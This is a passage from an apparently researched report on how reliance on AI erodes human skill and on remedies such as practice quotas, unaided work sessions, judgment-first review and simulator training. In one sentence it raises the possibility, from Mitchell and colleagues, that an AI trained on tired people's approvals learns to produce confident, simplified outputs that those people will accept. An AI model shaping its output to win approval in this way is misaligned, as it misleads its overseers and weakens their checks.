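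The same calculation for the senior employee gives a small loss, because she has less room to improve and extra skill costs more in wages at her level. The firm therefore aims for a standard of about 253 tasks, helps people below it and lets the skills of anyone above it decline, which in a software company would include the person best at finding faults.

These results depend heavily on how often the AI fails and what a failure costs. With the other settings unchanged, the firm would give nobody hands-on work if it expected the AI to fail less than about 10% of the time in the second period. This cut-off is high partly because the model has only one later period in which skill can be useful, and partly because a task missed during an outage counts the same as any other. If tasks during an outage were worth ten times as much, as the payment repair might be, the cut-off would fall to about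 1%.

Keeping skill steady also takes more hands-on work as the AI improves. People need to do 57% of the work to keep their skill from falling when the AI fails 45% of the time, and 92% when it fails 5% of the time. Part of this increase comes from an assumption that people learn best from an AI that sometimes works and sometimes fails, so a very reliable one gives them little practice. If hands-on work taught people equally well at any level of reliability, 70% would be enough rather than 92%. A company that switches the AI off for practice may be closer to this second case.

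Singh and colleagues explain how a firm could estimate these quantities, for example by giving employees some tasks without AI and recording how their scores change, but they have not made any estimates themselves.

### Who pays when people can leave

Even if practice is worthwhile, the employer may not benefit from it. Singh and colleagues start from a 1962 argument by the economist Gary Becker. Suppose a year of fault-finding practice makes an engineer worth $10,000 a year more to any software company. Other companies will offer her up to $10,000 more, so her employer must match them or lose her. Either way, it can't recover the cost of the practice. Becker concluded that in a competitive market workers pay for such general training themselves, by accepting lower wages while they learn.

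Some skills are useful at only one firm, so other employers won't pay for them. Knowing about the undocumented arrangement with one bank, for example, is valuable to the engineer's current employer and almost nobody else, so the engineer and the employer can share the cost and benefit of the training. An employer therefore has more reason to pay for practice on its own systems than for general practice in debugging. Employers may also pay for general training if it raises productivity more than wages, as Acemoglu and Pischke argued in 1999. The employer in the table above is in this position, because it keeps about a third of the value of the novice's extra skill.

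In a second version of their model, Singh and colleagues have two identical firms compete for staff. Both pay the same market wage for a given level of skill, so people choose between them partly by how much skill each job will build. Hands-on work becomes a way to attract staff, and firms now favour senior people for it. In the table, involving the senior employee reduces output by a third as much as involving the novice, because her skill is closer to the AI's. Extra skill also raises her future pay more.

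The policy can therefore switch from training the weakest employees to training the strongest. This could leave novices with little practice and lead to never-skilling. But Singh and colleagues prove this switch only for the final period, when the firm has no later failures to prepare for, and only for people fairly close to the AI's level. In the first period, when the firm has both motives, they prove that mobility reduces hands-on work, as Becker predicted, if people give little weight to skill when they choose a job. They use examples to show that other outcomes are possible.

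In one of these examples, the first firm trains its staff fully, while the second trains nobody and later hires from the same pool of workers. The second firm earns about 3.6% more per worker. The example assumes an AI that fails 72% of the time at first, so the exact figure means little, but the temptation to let a rival do the training is familiar. A requirement that applies to every employer, as licensing does for pilots, would reduce that temptation.

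### A manager who sees the loss coming

Managers may also choose to let skill decline when they know exactly what will happen. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a worker whose AI never fails but whose skill still affects the quality of ordinary work. The decision-maker chooses the share of work u to give to the AI. In a simple version of their formulas, with the worker's original skill S set at 1:

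output = S + u − u²

The term u − u² is the AI's contribution, which grows more slowly as use increases. If use stays constant, skill drifts towards 1 − u. At the learning and forgetting rate in most of Caosun and Aral's examples, the gap between skill and that level halves every 2.3 years.

Giving slightly more work to the AI raises output immediately, while the loss of skill arrives over several years. Someone who discounts the future at a yearly rate r will balance the two by choosing:

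u = ½ × [1 − 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + r)]

Caosun and Aral use an r of 0.10 for a worker planning a ten-year career and 0.33 for a manager who expects to stay for three years. The table shows the results, with output and skill before AI set at 100.

| | Worker chooses | Manager chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work given to the AI | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| Output just after adoption | 110.9 | 119.3 |
| Time until output falls below 100 | 6.9 years | 4.5 years |
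| Output in the long run | 98.4 | 93.1 |
| Unaided skill in the long run | 87.5 | 73.8 |
| Value to the worker over time, compared with no AI | +1.6% | −0.3% |

Both choices eventually leave the worker less productive than before the AI arrived. The worker would still make the first choice, because seven years of higher output outweigh a small permanent loss. The manager's choice leaves the worker worse off than if nobody had adopted the AI. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap. Output under the manager's choice stays above its old level for four and a half years, so a manager who leaves after three never sees it fall below that level.

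In this model, a worker who controls her own use of AI can't fall into the trap, because she could always choose not to use it. But she can if someone with a shorter time horizon decides for her, or if she values her skill for reasons the firm ignores, such as being able to find another job. The loss in this example is small, but the table counts everything the worker produces as her gain. The loss would be larger if the firm kept the early gains as profit.

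Warning the manager about skill loss won't help much, because he already expects it. Caosun and Aral suggest tying part of a manager's bonus to how skilled the team is several years later, as companies already do with some delayed share awards. This would require regular tests of how well the team works without AI, because output looks good in the years when skill is falling.

Caosun and Aral's model differs from Singh and colleagues' on which workers keep their skill. Caosun and Aral find that when the AI helps weaker workers most and depends little on their expertise, novices can hand over more and more work until they have no skill left, while experienced colleagues use little AI and keep improving. In Singh and colleagues' model, the firm trains novices most when there is no job mobility. The results differ because Singh and colleagues' firm needs somebody to take over when the AI fails,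 and novices are the cheapest to improve. In Caosun and Aral's model the AI never fails, so the firm has no reason to prepare anyone to take over.

Caosun and Aral also assume that using AI always reduces skill. The Polish trainees who found more adenomas after learning with a detection tool are a possible exception, as are the students who asked an assistant for explanations. The model leaves out new skills, such as designing systems or judging AI output. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) assume that people choose how much effort to put into their work. They also find that more AI assistance can lower productivity if the assistance affects skill or the AI is unreliable.

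The damage may stay hidden even longer in a firm that employs both juniors and seniors. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends Caosun and Aral's model to such a firm, in which juniors can become seniors only by practising on work the AI doesn't cover. In the main simulation, the firm loses no output until 2032 and only 1.5% by 2035, but its capacity for the work AI doesn't cover is down by 41% to 79% over 2035 to 2050. These dates deserve little weight, because Catrinescu assumes the pace of adoption and doesn't measure how fast experts' knowledge passes into AI systems. The gap between the two losses is more informative, since a firm that tracked only its output would notice very little.

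### Why it can be hard to go back

An organisation that regrets depending on AI can't simply return to its old way of working, because its people are no longer as good at it. Researchers have used two models from late 2026 to study how this loss of skill affects a population of workers who copy whichever colleagues seem to be doing best.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) sets the value of an expert's unaided work at 1 and slowly varies the basic value of AI-assisted work. In the main example, most people work without AI until the basic value of AI-assisted work reaches about 0.93, and then nearly everyone switches. If the AI later becomes worse or more expensive, they keep using it until that value drops to about 0.33, because by then their own unaided work is worth little. The gap between the two switching points narrows if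 AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar things, which gives anyone who works differently an advantage.

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, finds that the chance of people going back to working without AI depends on how fast they relearn, not on how fast they forget. The first person to give up AI starts with almost no skill and does badly for a while. Others will follow only if she recovers enough skill before she goes back to using it. At one speed of relearning, the population gives up AI only if AI-assisted work is worth less than 0.32 of an expert's. Doubling the speed raises this limit to 0.49, so people give up AI while it is still fairly useful.

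A temporary period of low AI prices can also have a lasting effect. Lambiotte doubles the AI's value from 0.6 to 1.2, as low prices might, and then restores it. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, roughly 16 weeks at the higher value are enough to leave the population dependent after it falls back. But skills adapt over about five weeks in this example, while in Caosun and Aral's model they take 2.3 years to recover half of what was lost. Neither rate comes from data on people who use AI. The Psychological Bulletin synthesis found a half-life of 6.5 months for accuracy, which lies between the two, but it mostly describes new learners who stopped practising completely.

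The people in both models copy one another and don't plan ahead. But a company can order its whole team to practise and pay them normally while they relearn, which gets them past the difficult early stage. This would be easier with people who once had the skill, since they usually relearn faster than they first learned. The models therefore seem more worrying for freelancers, students and professions in which each person decides alone.

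### Skills worth letting go

An organisation can't keep every skill that automation replaces, and shouldn't try to. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which using calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills. It also notes that Plato objected to writing as a substitute for memory, yet few people would give up writing to regain the memory skills it replaced. The paper acknowledges that it is still unclear whether generative AI will follow the same pattern.

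If a calculator breaks, its owner can pick up another that will give the same answer, so an accountant doesn't need to practise long division in case every calculator fails at once. Dropping a skill is much safer when a replacement tool is easy to get, mistakes are easy to notice, or people can relearn the skill before its absence does much damage. Data entry and standard letters, which Caosun and Aral give as examples of work worth automating completely, probably meet at least one of these conditions.

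The fixed-asset accountants who lost their software, and later relearned the work, are a borderline case. Their manager may have been right that the software was worth having, since years of manual depreciation exercises could easily have cost more than one round of corrections by the supplier. The company's mistake was probably not finding out that its accountants had lost the skill. If it had known, it could have arranged outside help before sending the reports to a client.

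### A second checker, a delay or a shutdown

A company can also prepare for an AI failure by paying for a second checker from another supplier, so that it relies less on its staff. By Gan and Gan's measure, catching 90% of faulty changes at a 5% false-alarm rate takes 8.56 units of ability. A second checker with a d' of 2.5 would supply 6.25 of these, if its evidence is independent of what the reviewers notice. The reviewers would then need to supply only 2.31 units, enough to catch about 45% of faults by themselves at the same false-alarm rate.

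The backup must still be running when the first checker stops. Suppose each service is unavailable 2% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down at once for about three and a half hours a year. If half of each one's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as an outage at a cloud provider they both use, that rises to about 88 hours. The export controls in June removed two models from the same company at once, so a second model from that company would have been a poor backup. Two checkers trained in similar ways may also overlook the same faults, and nobody would notice this from their uptime.

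Delay is cheaper still when the work can wait, as 29 of the engineer's 30 changes could. It works best in a short outage. If 30 new changes arrived every working day, a three-week outage would leave 450 waiting, many of which would depend on others in the queue. A team could limit the backlog by having its agents stop writing new code until somebody can check it, but it would then lose their output as well.

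Stopping the service protects people from a wrong decision but leaves them without any decision. An online shop can close its checkout for an hour, and customers will probably prefer this to being charged twice. A hospital with patients waiting can't stop as easily. Shutting down can also take skill, since someone may have to decide which parts of a system can stop without damaging the rest.

Delay and shutdown also depend on somebody knowing that the AI has failed. Everyone notices an outage, but nothing alerts people when a running AI approves a bad change. To catch that kind of failure, the company needs a second checker or a person who can recognise the mistake.

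Most companies could sensibly combine these measures. If only one change in 30 is urgent, a few engineers who are highly skilled at working without AI could handle the urgent ones while everything else waits. This would cost much less than keeping the whole team in practice. But the company would then depend on a few people with very marketable skills, so it would have to pay them well and train more of them than it needs.

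### Work that nobody can do by hand

A human reserve makes less sense once the AI does work that no employee could do alone. Singh and colleagues leave this case out because they assume everyone keeps at least some unaided skill.

Sometimes people can still do the work, but there is too much of it. If agents produce 1,000 changes a day and the whole team can review only 200, the skill to keep in reserve is choosing the right 200. The company can practise making this choice and decide in advance which customers or functions come first.

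In other cases, no number of people could take over the AI's work. A system may weigh thousands of factors within a second, or its code may have grown so large and unfamiliar that nobody can trace a fault through it. Practising the AI's job would then be pointless, but people could learn to recognise an unacceptable result, stop the system safely and run an older, simpler method. The company would have to keep that method working and accept that it may serve far fewer customers.

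If there is no older method and the service can't safely stop, training staff will not provide a fallback. The company would need a second system independent enough to take over, or it should not let the first one become indispensable. This choice is easiest to make before the AI takes over, while people can still do the work another way.

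## Keeping manual practice within daily work

If people can still do the work by hand, the most direct way to preserve that ability is to leave some of the work to them. Nuclear and airline regulators have required this for decades, mostly by counting shifts or landings. Some employers that use AI now do something similar, or ask people to write down their own answer before they see the AI's. These methods exercise different skills, and it is unclear whether most of them preserve skill for months or years.

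### Counting shifts and landings

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses*, each operator of an American power reactor must actively do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, about 11% of full-time work. At reactors that don't generate power, the minimum is four hours a quarter.

Before going back on shift, an operator who falls short must work 40 hours in her position under another operator's direction. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all the required shift handovers. The tour and handovers probably do little for her skill at the controls, but they show her what has changed while she was away, so this part of the rule addresses the out-of-the-loop problem as well as skill decay.

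The rule doesn't specify what must happen during those shifts, so if the plant runs smoothly all quarter, an operator can meet the minimum without handling an abnormal event. Her shifts keep her familiar with the plant and its routines, but not with emergencies, which she has to practise in a separate requalification programme.

The equivalent rule for airline pilots is much lighter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification*, a pilot needs at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. The pilot may do all three in an approved simulator, provided the crew runs it like a normal flight and doesn't use the simulator's controls to skip ahead to the next approach. According to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, regaining this qualification in the simulator has always been a routine chore for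 relief pilots on international flights.

A pilot who lapses has to make three takeoffs and landings supervised by a check pilot. One takeoff must include a simulated engine failure, and one landing must follow an instrument approach to the lowest limit the airline is authorised to use. The check pilot then certifies that she is proficient, but can ask for more manoeuvres first. A pilot who never lapses only has to make the landings to satisfy this rule, although other rules also require regular proficiency checks.

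The airline rule doesn't explicitly require pilots to land by hand. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualifications*, which covers captains at charter and commuter operators, does count only takeoffs and landings that the pilot made as "sole manipulator of the flight controls." Even then, a pilot could meet the minimum with a few minutes of hand flying. Neither rule requires practice at navigating without the flight management computer, which the pilots tested by Casner and colleagues had the most trouble with.

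### Encouraging pilots to fly by hand

In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), that encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand, for example when their workload was low, but set no minimum. An analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors, and the agency warned that continuous use of the autopilot could weaken pilots' ability to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into an undesired state. The European regulator issued a bulletin in April, EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013), whose recommendations were also voluntary.

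The DOT Office of Inspector General later visited nine randomly selected airlines for its audit report, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but they had no industry-wide analysis to support this. Only two of the nine airlines had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. The FAA had encouraged more hand flying but could not tell whether pilots were doing more of it.

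Two of the nine carriers discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One told pilots to "fly the aircraft with the highest level of automation" and restricted hand flying to "low-threat" environments, but its senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. The auditors noted that this policy appeared to reflect the FAA's recommendation. An airline could therefore follow the advice to practise in easy conditions and leave its pilots with almost no practice.

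Training didn't clearly make up for this. None of the nine carriers' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots had to fly by hand. One pilot who conducted evaluations on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of an error while being graded. This is sensible in an exam, and engineers would probably rely on AI in the same way if their manager held mistakes in unaided work against them.

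The auditors recommended that the FAA develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough training to maintain their manual skills. The FAA agreed and pointed to a recent rule that added manual manoeuvres to simulator training. The auditors left the recommendation open because the agency hadn't explained how it knew the extra training would be enough.

The FAA went further in a second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017). It recommended that airlines encourage pilots to fly the whole departure and arrival by hand at least periodically, and potentially the entire flight. It wanted the captain to decide each time, after considering factors such as weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The FAA advised against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night. It also advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported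 them.

The FAA's current advisory circular, *Flightpath Management* (2022), repeats the advice on quotas and adds that airlines should regularly evaluate how well pilots fly by hand. Familiar exercises may not reveal a pilot's real level of skill, so the FAA suggests less predictable ones, such as flying a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. Pilots should also practise with different parts of the automation switched off, including the flight director.

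None of this guidance is binding. Leonidov (2025) points out in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* that the rules still don't require regular manual practice between annual proficiency checks.

### Why a count of hours doesn't secure competence

The long-haul captains tested by Haslbeck and colleagues averaged 3.4 landings a month, enough to meet the American 90-day minimum in less than a month. Yet about a quarter of them strayed further from the approach path than licensing rules allow. Recent practice predicts manual skill, but a required minimum can be too low to ensure it.

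A count also gives all practice equal weight. An engineer who has to review code by hand for ten hours a month can spend all ten on changes to the wording of a web page. Pilots' own descriptions of their practice are not a much better guide. The auditors cite work by Gillen in which 80% of 30 airline pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The pilots then flew several manoeuvres using only basic instruments, and their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale where 4 was the FAA's standard. Many of them may have been practising with a flight director, which would have prepared them poorly for this test.

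The FAA would accept a quota that had scientific support, but it is hard to find any. Leonidov, who works for the airline VietJet Air, tries to work out how often pilots should practise from a standard model of forgetting:

skill after t months = starting skill × e^(−λt)

The forgetting rate λ is larger when skill fades faster. Leonidov wants pilots to practise before their skill falls below 80% of its starting level, and cites a 30% decline in cognitive flying skills over four months. That gives a λ of about 0.089 per month, so a pilot would reach the 80% limit after about two and a half months. If the decline over four months were 10%, the pilot would reach it after eight and a half months.

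The two-and-a-half-month interval depends almost entirely on the figure of a 30% decline over four months, which looks unreliable. Leonidov attributes the figure to Casner and colleagues, but they tested working pilots only once, so they couldn't have measured a loss over four months. The four-month gap appears to come from the 1971 experiment that prompted their study. An airline that adopted the interval would be basing its quota on a formula with little evidence behind it.

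An organisation could instead decide what performance it needs, test people without the AI every few months, and give more unaided work to those whose scores fall and less to those who pass comfortably. Gan and Gan argue for this approach because counting course hours or approval clicks doesn't establish that people are learning. A performance standard may also cost less than an hours quota. In their simulation, requiring people to catch at least half of all errors in any outage costs nothing extra for the organisations with the two weaker checkers, whose staff already meet the standard. It adds about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the best checker. An hours quota could impose costs on all three.

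Counting practice is still easier than testing skill. Tests large enough to reveal a small decline take a lot of time, but anyone can check each week whether the engineer did her unaided reviews. A modest minimum keeps practice from disappearing between tests, and the tests show whether the minimum is high enough. Reactor operators must meet a minimum and also take tests.

As Gan and Gan summarise the European Union's AI Act, Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could cope if part of the system became unavailable.

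A hospital could appoint a doctor with 28 years of experience to oversee a diagnostic system and plausibly satisfy Article 26 on her first day. It is less clear that the hospital would still satisfy it after she had spent three years reading the system's answers. On a strict interpretation, she must stay competent for as long as she has the role, so the hospital would have to keep her in practice. But neither the hospital nor a regulator will know whether she is still competent unless someone tests her without the system.

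### Making room for practice in work with AI

Singh and colleagues list several ways institutions already keep people involved. Some set aside places or times for work without AI. Others make people handle a minimum number of cases unaided before they can use AI, or give them access in stages. A related approach is to have people commit to a judgment before they consult the AI. The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI on it.

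Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) give a longer list of proposals in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by researchers at the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society. They argue that supervising AI agents wears away the abilities that supervision requires. Some of their proposals keep a person's attention on the decision in front of her, while others maintain her skills over time.

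| Arrangement | What it exercises | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions without AI | The whole task, on the current system | Faults too rare to turn up in a session |
| Unaided cases before access | Learning the task for the first time | Upkeep after access begins |
| Own judgment before the AI's | Diagnosis and decision | Carrying out the work, such as writing a repair |
| Control returned at intervals | Taking over a task partway through | Long stretches of unaided work |

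Sessions without AI come closest to the hand flying that the FAA encourages. If the engineer spends every Thursday morning reviewing and repairing code by hand, she practises everything from noticing a problem to fixing it. Because the work is real, she also learns how the payment system has changed, which a stock exercise written two years ago wouldn't teach her. Regular manual work would likewise have forced the fixed-asset accountants to keep up with tax law.

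These sessions are easy to cancel in a busy week. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers remove productivity targets that discourage careful oversight, and the same reasoning applies to targets that discourage practice. If the engineer's manager judges her by the number of changes she completes, she will look less productive for spending Thursday mornings on practice.

Requiring newcomers to complete a minimum number of cases unaided before they can use AI is meant to prevent never-skilling. The requirement makes most sense when the AI would otherwise do the step they need to learn, like the assistant that wrote code for people learning the Trio library. The case is weaker for AI that corrects a learner's own attempt, since the Polish trainees who learned colonoscopy with a detection tool later did better when working without it. A fixed number of cases also has the same weakness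 as a quota of hours, because one trainee may be ready after 50 cases and another may need 300. A test of unaided performance would be a better condition for access.

Committing to a judgment first helps protect against anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. Before seeing the AI reviewer's verdict, the engineer writes down whether she thinks a change is safe and why. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this also leaves a record for later analysis. Once the team knows which changes were faulty, it can use the record to calculate the engineer's hit and false-alarm rates on ordinary work, without organising a separate test.

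Those rates may differ from her performance in an outage, because she knows the AI will check the change after her. If she finds the exercise tedious, she may write "looks safe" every time. Committing first could also make people cling to their own view when the AI is right. Singh and colleagues describe a radiology study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve performance on average, partly because radiologists gave them too little weight.

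Another option is to let people choose whether and when to see the AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues propose this because it preserves the chance to work unaided. But it requires a lot of self-discipline, and an engineer with a deadline will probably look at the answer. Singh and colleagues cite work by Poulidis and colleagues in which learners asked for too much help even when they understood the long-term harm.

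Organisations can also hand control back to people at intervals. An agent might stop partway through every tenth payment change and leave the engineer to finish it. She would have to find out what the agent had done and what remained, as she would in a real takeover. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people between aided and unaided versions of the same task over a longer period. Rotation gives people more practice at the work itself than short handovers do, but less practice at picking up a task partway through.

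### Staying alert and staying skilled

Many of the other measures Mitchell and colleagues propose are meant to keep people alert. Agents frequently ask for permission to continue, and users who approve request after request stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. The agent could ask only about decisions that need human judgment, or group related changes for a person to review together. At high-stakes moments, it could ask, "What evidence would change your mind?" Employers could also require breaks and divide long jobs among several people.

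An employer could also look for signs of fatigue. If the engineer approves complicated changes as quickly as simple ones, or disagrees with the agent less and less often, she may have stopped checking properly. A missed seeded error is more direct evidence, and the employer could respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job well. For example, an engineer who knows her reviews are timed can leave a change open on her screen without reading it.

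Careless approval may also affect the AI, because developers can use people's approvals as a training signal. A system could then learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that a tired person will accept. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, not as something they have observed.

Gan and Gan did not test any of these measures. They draw on earlier experiments with designs that make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, and note early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. These experiments concern decisions people make while using the AI. An engineer who pauses and rejects a bad suggestion has avoided a mistake, but that doesn't show she could find the same fault by herself in six months. Warning people is even less promising. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that training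 and instructions had not prevented automation bias, even among experts.

The evidence that practice preserves skill comes mostly from observing pilots, and it concerns hand flying rather than work with AI. The closest research to a study of rotation is on colonoscopy, where the Polish and Japanese doctors both alternated between working with and without AI. Unaided detection fell in Poland but not in Japan. Neither study had a comparison group that always used AI, so the results don't show whether alternating protected skill. The Polish rate might have fallen further if the doctors had always used AI.

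People's attitude to AI may also affect how much they practise. Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026), in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, surveyed 403 professional writers. Those who saw AI as a rival reported doing more to maintain their skills. Those who saw it mainly as a collaborator reported higher productivity and satisfaction, but their habits suggested that their skills would deteriorate. Writers who strongly held both views reported that they were highly productive and did a lot to maintain their skills, though they were less satisfied than those who saw AI only as a collaborator. The survey didn't test anyone's writing, and the direction of cause is unclear, since writers who already work hard at their craft may be more likely to see AI as a rival.

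Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the harm is modest and will shrink as people adapt to agents, just as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it works through a long plan. This is a good reason to expect that supervising agents will remain demanding, though it gives less support to any particular remedy.

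An employer who has to choose now should probably rely mainly on regular unaided work on the tasks that matter. It exercises the skill people will need in an outage, and it doesn't depend on a subtle effect of how the software presents its answers. Judgment-first review is easy to add and worthwhile mainly because it reduces anchoring and produces useful records. A randomised trial could show whether either practice preserves skill by assigning some experienced engineers to a weekly session without AI and others to judgment-first review, then testing everyone unaided six months later.

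### Practice on real patients and customers

Practicing without AI during daily work lowers output in the short term, and patients and customers bear part of that loss. In a hospital, for example, a doctor working without AI may miss a growth that it would have helped find.

The Norwegian colonoscopy study gives a rough idea of how much patients could lose from doctors' practice without AI. If the tool caused all of the improvement among the less experienced doctors, one of them who did 100 colonoscopies without it for practice would find polyps in about eight fewer patients than if she had used it. The experienced doctors did no better with AI than without it, so their patients might lose little or nothing. The patients with the most to lose are therefore those treated by learners, who need the practice most.

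When doctors practise without AI, the benefit goes largely to future patients, who will have a more capable doctor if the AI fails. Medicine already accepts a similar trade-off when trainees treat patients under supervision. But a patient whose doctor switches off a working tool could fairly ask why. The hospital should have some evidence that the practice preserves a skill it needs, so that it can answer her honestly. It should also avoid giving all the unaided care to the patients least likely to complain.

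Operators can reduce the harm by practising where mistakes matter less. Pilots can use the FAA's list of things to consider before flying by hand to do this, and they also have a colleague monitoring them. The engineer could start with changes that are easy to reverse. But easy cases give limited practice, and if the employer defines low risk too strictly, there may be hardly any left, as at the airline whose pilots never flew in a "low-threat" environment.

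Where the work allows it, a better way is for the person to finish the task by hand and then have the AI check it before anything takes effect. This is easy in software, because an AI reviewer can run on an engineer's code before it reaches customers. The check can also show her faults she missed, which she might never learn about after an ordinary session without AI. But she may search less carefully if she expects the AI to catch her mistakes, as the radiologists in the breast-screening experiment seem to have done. An employer could reduce this risk by recording her verdict before the check and later comparing it with the AI's.

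In colonoscopy a second check is harder, because going back over the same stretch of bowel prolongs the procedure. A hospital might run the detection tool silently and, before the doctor fully withdraws the camera, show her anything the tool flagged that she passed over. The hospital would have to test whether this catches enough of what she misses.

Some skills cannot be practiced safely during daily work. The pilots Casner and colleagues tested needed practice flying with false airspeed readings, but no airline would block an aircraft's airspeed sensors with passengers aboard.

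## Simulator training for rare and abnormal events

In a simulator, an instructor can simulate blocked airspeed sensors without putting anyone at risk, watch how the pilot responds, then reset the flight and repeat the failure. A pilot may never meet this failure in thirty years of flying, but she can practice it four times in an hour of training. She can also get it completely wrong and see what happens as a result.

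Simulators also give faster feedback. An engineer who approves a faulty change to a payment system may not learn of the fault until weeks later, when she no longer remembers why the change looked safe. In a simulator, she can see payments fail within minutes and review the change while she still remembers her reasoning.

The main drawback of simulator training is that trainees usually expect something to go wrong, and often know what it will be. Several research teams have tested whether people can still use skills practised this way when a failure surprises them.

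### A session for reactor operators

American reactor operators have to practise emergencies as well as work a minimum number of shifts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (online edition, eCFR), each operator must complete a requalification programme that lasts no more than two years and then repeats. Operators must also pass a written examination and an annual operating test.

The standard programme lists 27 operations and abnormal events. Operators go through 12 every year, including startup, shutdown, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. They go through the other 15 every two years, including misplaced control rods, a broken steam line and a fault in an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction. They can use a simulator for any they don't do at the plant. A plant may replace the list with a programme based on an analysis of its operators' work, if the Nuclear Regulatory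 Commission (NRC) approves.

Suppose an instructor is planning a session on loss of feedwater, the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor. She starts with the operator's records, which must note any weaknesses found in earlier tests, and with recent changes to the plant. She decides that one pump will fail while another is out for maintenance. Before the session, she writes down what a competent operator should do and how quickly, so that she won't have to grade from a general impression afterwards.

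The operator takes over the simulated plant as she would on a normal shift. Twenty minutes later a pump stops and several alarms sound. She has to work out which alarms matter, check them against other instruments, choose a procedure and carry it out. The annual test covers these skills and teamwork in the control room. During training the instructor can freeze the simulator, ask the operator what the plant will do next, and return to the moment before the failure, but during a test the instructor lets the simulation run.

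In the debrief, the instructor and operator compare the recorded data with what the operator remembers. If she started the backup pump four minutes late, she may have missed the falling water level, or seen it at once and followed the wrong procedure. Either mistake could be graded "too slow", but they call for different practice. *The Effect of Expertise during Simulated Flight Emergencies on the Autonomic Response*, a study of military pilots, calls the debrief crucial because it brings out how learners think about a problem. The operator can then try the failure again with a change, such as a faulty gauge.

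An operator who performs clearly poorly enters an accelerated training programme. If she doesn't meet the requirements, the NRC can require more training before she returns to duty. NRC inspectors also check how well each plant tests its operators and maintains its simulator.

Regulators took some time to trust simulators. According to the Federal Register (2001), early objections were that the technology was in doubt and that few simulators matched a specific plant. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made a simulator part of every operating test, but still required licence applicants to make five significant changes to the reaction or power level on the real plant. Under the current rules, applicants can make these changes either on the plant or on a simulator that models its most recent load of fuel.

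### How much real practice a simulator hour replaces

When people can learn a task both in a simulator and for real, an organisation can measure how well the practice transfers. The usual measure is the transfer effectiveness ratio:

ratio = (real-task hours needed without the simulator − real-task hours needed with it) ÷ simulator hours

Suppose new engineers need 40 supervised hours on live incidents before they can trace payment faults alone. Their company gives different groups 5, 10 or 20 hours in a simulator first. A supervised live hour costs $200 and a simulator hour costs $100. The figures in the table are invented.

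| Simulator hours | Live hours still needed | Ratio for all simulator hours | Ratio for the added hours | Cost per engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | – | – | $8,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.6 | 1.6 | $6,900 |
| 10 | 28 | 1.2 | 0.8 | $6,600 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.3 | $7,000 |

The first five simulator hours save eight live hours. They can save more time than they take because an instructor can run one fault after another, while an engineer on live work may wait days for the next one. The next five simulator hours save only four live hours, and the last ten save three. By then the engineer has learned most of what she can from the simulator, and she has to learn the rest, such as the oddities of the live system, on the job.

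A simulator hour costs half as much as a live one here, so it pays for itself only if it saves at least half a live hour. With an overall ratio of 0.75, the 20-hour course is cheaper than using no simulator, but its last ten hours cost $1,000 and saved $600. A company deciding how much simulator time to buy should therefore look at the ratio for the added hours.

The ratio can also be negative if people pick up habits they later have to unlearn. In stall training, for example, pilots sometimes wait before reacting so they can feel the aircraft start to shake. Some aviation trainers worry that this teaches them to hold back when a warning sounds.

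The ratio isn't much use for rare failures. Nobody uses passenger flights to practice for blocked airspeed sensors, so a simulator has no real flight hours to save. The ratio also measures how quickly people learn a skill, so it is little help in judging how well a simulator keeps a veteran in practice. To judge a simulator for either purpose, an employer needs to test people on a version of the failure they haven't rehearsed.

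### Which details have to be realistic

A simulator that looks exactly like the workplace can still omit the hard part of the job. The reactor rules emphasise how the simulator behaves. It has to respond to the operator's actions as the plant would, in normal conditions and in accidents, and the plant has to keep testing it and correcting any discrepancies. The controls matter too, since the operator must find the same switches in an emergency, but the rules contain much less about making the room look convincing.

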